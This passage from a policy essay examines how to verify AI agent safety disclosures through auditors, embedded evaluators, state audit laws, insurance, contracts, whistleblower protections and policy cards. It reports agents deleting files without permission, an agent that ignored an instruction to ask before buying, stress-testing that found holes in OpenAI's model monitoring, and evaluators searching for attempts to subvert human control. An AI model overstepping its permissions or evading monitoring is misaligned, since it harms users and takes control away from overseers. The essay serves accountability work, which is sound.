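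The researchers would need about 64 agents in each of the three groups, or roughly 190 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. That is more than six times as many as the AI Agent Index covered, so most would have to come from small companies. Many would use the same few models, but a general improvement in a model would help all three groups, so it wouldn't look like an effect of the cards. But if a published card led the platform to fix a fault for everyone, the experiment would underestimate the benefit of disclosure.

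The researchers would also need an exception for dangerous flaws, such as one that lets strangers empty customers' bank accounts. It would be wrong to keep a builder unaware of such flaws, so the researchers would have to report them immediately and account for this in the analysis. The results might not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which already test their agents and attract far more attention when they publish. The results would apply best to the smaller companies that build on other developers' models, and these companies rarely publish a card.

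## Outside checks on what companies disclose

Even if an experiment showed that cards make agents safer, somebody would still have to check whether each card is true. Auditors, insurers, customers and employees can all do some of this checking, and some of them can penalize a developer for a false statement. Most of these checks are new, and the main audit laws won't have practical effect until 2028.

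### What an auditor can check

Suppose a safety card reports that an agent deleted files without permission in 2% of 500 tasks. An outsider could test the agent by running it on new tasks and counting the deletions, which requires only access to the agent. Checking the card would require the developer's internal records of the original 500 tasks, to see whether the developer counted correctly. If the developer's safety framework bans the release of any agent with a rate above 1%, an outsider could also check compliance by asking who approved this one. That would require meeting minutes, messages and staff who are willing to talk.

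METR's *Updates* lists its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, along with several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic gave adequate evidence for its major claims. Anthropic had relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, including internal research tests and a survey of how its staff use the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

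Outsiders can also attack a safeguard that a card describes. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Checking only whether OpenAI monitors its models, as it says it does, would have missed them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could verify and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to auditing claims about losing control of AI, but a much weaker one for ordinary agent failures. If a company reports ten deletions, for example, anyone with the logs can recount them.

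### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, METR proposed how outsiders should assess a company's unreleased models. Assessors would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

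In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR favours assessing a whole company at intervals over assessing one model at its public release. The Hugging Face breach supports this approach because OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind it, so no release would have prompted a test.

Anthropic has come closest to what METR wants. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after the proposal, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction.

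Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The difference in power matters at least as much, because METR can only publish, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change.

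OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. The company's first agreements, announced on November 16, fall short of that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for attempts by models to subvert human control. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine one large training run, and the interpretability company Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

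Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the agreements, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

The terms also make it hard to use what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a figure in a card is wrong, Apollo may be able to report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This is still more useful than saying nothing, but readers wouldn't know which figure to doubt.

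### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can cover anything from a two-day visit to years of inspection. Accountants deal with this by stating how much assurance they give. With limited assurance, they say they found nothing to suggest a statement is wrong. With reasonable assurance, they do much more work and say the statement is right in all material respects.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI companies in January 2026, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Printing the grade on a card would help buyers who can't judge the audit themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also mentions AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that covers their independence,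 access and transparency.

### Money, expertise and secrets

An auditor who depends on the audited company for income has a reason to be lenient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued against such outside business ties. Nonprofits aren't fully independent either. METR, for example, accepts model access and free usage from the companies it studies.

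An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-measure some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, though there are so few qualified auditors that the result of random assignment would be fairly predictable.

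Money doesn't seem to limit the supply of outside checks. METR secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that it handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Its members acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, Mother Jones reports.

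Companies also worry about leaking secrets, with some reason. An evaluator may work for several rivals, and METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic withholds its model architecture for fear of leaks, and METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions are sensible, but they shouldn't stop a company from letting auditors report a failure rate.

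### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework, which OpenAI's voluntary assessments do not do. The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue over the findings, and the public gets a redacted summary. But a developer with a vague framework will find the audit easy to pass, and the audit need not cover anything that appears only in a safety card, such as a rate of unwanted purchases.

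California has no such requirement. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. An auditor may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, though an auditor may still favor a company in the hope of being hired again.

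Developers don't have to use these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a modest reason to pay for an audit, but not immunity. The organisations must send the state a yearly report on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings about any company. An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

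The other bill creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier text barred them from doing so for 12 months after the audit, while the final one bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for the company's voluntary scheme.

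### Insurance and certification

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a direct interest in whether a card is accurate. If an agent handles n tasks a year, fails in a share p of them and causes an average loss L each time, the insurer can expect to pay:

expected claims = n × p × L

If an agent performs 10,000 tasks a year and 2% of them fail, at a loss of $100 each, the insurer would expect to pay $20,000 a year. If the developer halved the failure rate by adding a recycle bin, the insurer would save $10,000, and a competitive insurer would pass some of that on as a lower premium. If the developer had lied about the rate in its application, the insurer could refuse to pay or cancel the policy. That would punish the developer but might leave the injured customer with nobody able to pay for the loss.

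Some products already work a little like this. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

Certification can give an insurer the figures it needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in July 2025, publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. It covers areas including security, reliability and data leaks, and requires regular outside testing of the agent itself. If a company builds on someone else's model and has no safety card for its own agent, certification could supply much of the missing information. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance based on this certification. The evidence of uptake is mostly announcements like this one,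 which give little information about how many agents are insured or whether certified agents fail less often.

Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. A blanket exclusion gives developers no reason to improve, because it treats a well-tested agent and an untested one alike. But insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a single flaw in a popular model could make thousands of agents fail on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

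### Writing a card into a contract

A large customer can make a test result a contractual commitment. If a hospital wants the 2% deletion rate in its contract, the clause would have to name the test, the agent's version and its permissions, and allow the hospital to repeat the test after every major update. It would also need to define what counts as failure, because results will vary by chance between tests.

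If the true rate is 2%, a test of 500 tasks will produce 16 or more deletions slightly less than 5% of the time. The hospital could set the limit at 16 and rarely accuse the developer wrongly. An agent with a true rate of 4% would reach that limit about 85% of the time. The contract could then give the hospital a refund, compensation for lost files or a right to end the agreement. Without such terms, the hospital would again have to argue that a past result was a warranty.

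The National Law Review advises buyers to make suppliers hand over audit summaries and certify that they comply with the state AI laws. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to request model, system or data cards when they buy large language models.

A buyer with enough bargaining power can probably get more from a contract than from any other mechanism here, but the benefits mostly stay with that buyer. A hospital, for example, may agree to keep its test results confidential, and a small clinic that accepts the standard terms will then never learn of them.

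### Employees who know the card is wrong

Staff can often spot a false statement long before an auditor does. SB 53 bans frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees.

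But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds the shopping agent, or a contractor who grades its tests, probably doesn't qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is a little harsh, since California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government, including a violation of SB 53. The main gap is for other staff who want to report something dangerous but legal.

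SB 53's whistleblower protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. The omission of evaluators matters more now that they work inside the companies. thezvi writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he expects them to discourage others from talking. A law could fix this by protecting employees who answer questions from an evaluator their employer has approved.

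### Rules the agent can't talk its way past

A policy card works earlier than the other mechanisms because software can block an action before anyone has to complain about it. Each rule in Mavračić's format has five parts: the actor, the action, its target, the condition under which the rule applies, and the effect, which can be to allow the action, deny it or pass it to a person. For example, a family could let its agent move photos but require approval before it deletes any. The card also specifies what evidence the system must log and how long to keep it.

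Such rules work well when software can recognise the action. A payment service can identify a $31 order as a purchase. But Operator bought the eggs by clicking on a web page, and a program that receives only the coordinates of a click may not recognise it as a purchase. Judging meaning is harder still. A rule can stop an agent from emailing strangers, but it can't reliably detect whether a permitted email to a customer contains something confidential.

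The rules also need to be enforced outside the model. If the agent merely reads the policy card as instructions, it can ignore them, just as Operator ignored the instruction to ask. The business that deploys the agent also writes the card. Mavračić's validation software checks only that the rules are complete and consistent, so a business could apparently write a valid card that allows almost everything.

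### Comparing the mechanisms

Bovens's test asks who can question the developer, judge its answer and impose a consequence.

| Mechanism | Who can ask questions | What they can see | Who judges | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Experts the developer invites | Internal systems, within agreed limits | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires, then the state | Evidence of compliance with the framework | The auditor, then a court | A fine |
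| California SB 813 audit | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the two agree | The auditor | Evidence for or against the developer in a lawsuit |
| Insurance | The insurer | The application and test results | The insurer, or a court in a dispute | A higher premium, a refused claim or no cover |
| Contract | The customer | Whatever the contract allows | The customer, then a court or arbitrator | A refund, damages or a lost sale |
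| Whistleblowing under SB 53 | Managers or the attorney general | What the employee knows | A court, if the state sues | An investigation or a fine |
| Policy card | Mainly the business that uses the agent | Logged actions | Software, then people | A blocked action |

Embedded evaluators can ask the best questions but have almost no power to punish a company. A big customer has that power but can't question the company as well. Combining the two would help. For example, a hospital's contract could let it leave if METR or a similar group finds a material error in the card.

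Victims of an agent have no say in who audits the company behind it unless they are also customers. Hugging Face, for example, would have had no say in who audited OpenAI. Victims who aren't customers still depend on regulators and courts.

### Cost, small developers and false assurance

Audits cost money, and so does supervising the auditors. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The cost of an audit is a weak objection for the companies that Illinois covers, because they all have revenue above $500 million and even a $5 million audit would take less than 1% of it.

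The objection is stronger for a start-up with ten employees. None of the audit laws discussed here applies to it, but its customers may demand a certificate that only bigger rivals can easily afford. Buyers could reduce the problem by requiring less extensive audits for agents that can do less. An agent that only drafts emails for a person to send doesn't need the same audit as one that can spend money.

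False assurance is the most serious worry. A reader who sees "independently audited" may trust an agent more, even if the auditor checked only whether the company had followed a vague framework. California tries to prevent this by requiring the agency to state that its criteria do not endorse any AI system, but few shoppers will visit the agency's website. Auditors would help more by stating, next to their conclusion, what they tested and what the company did not let them see. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and METR has promised to describe the limits of its work at Anthropic. A short audit of one training run can still be useful to a buyer if the auditor discloses that scope, because the buyer then knows to ask about everything else.
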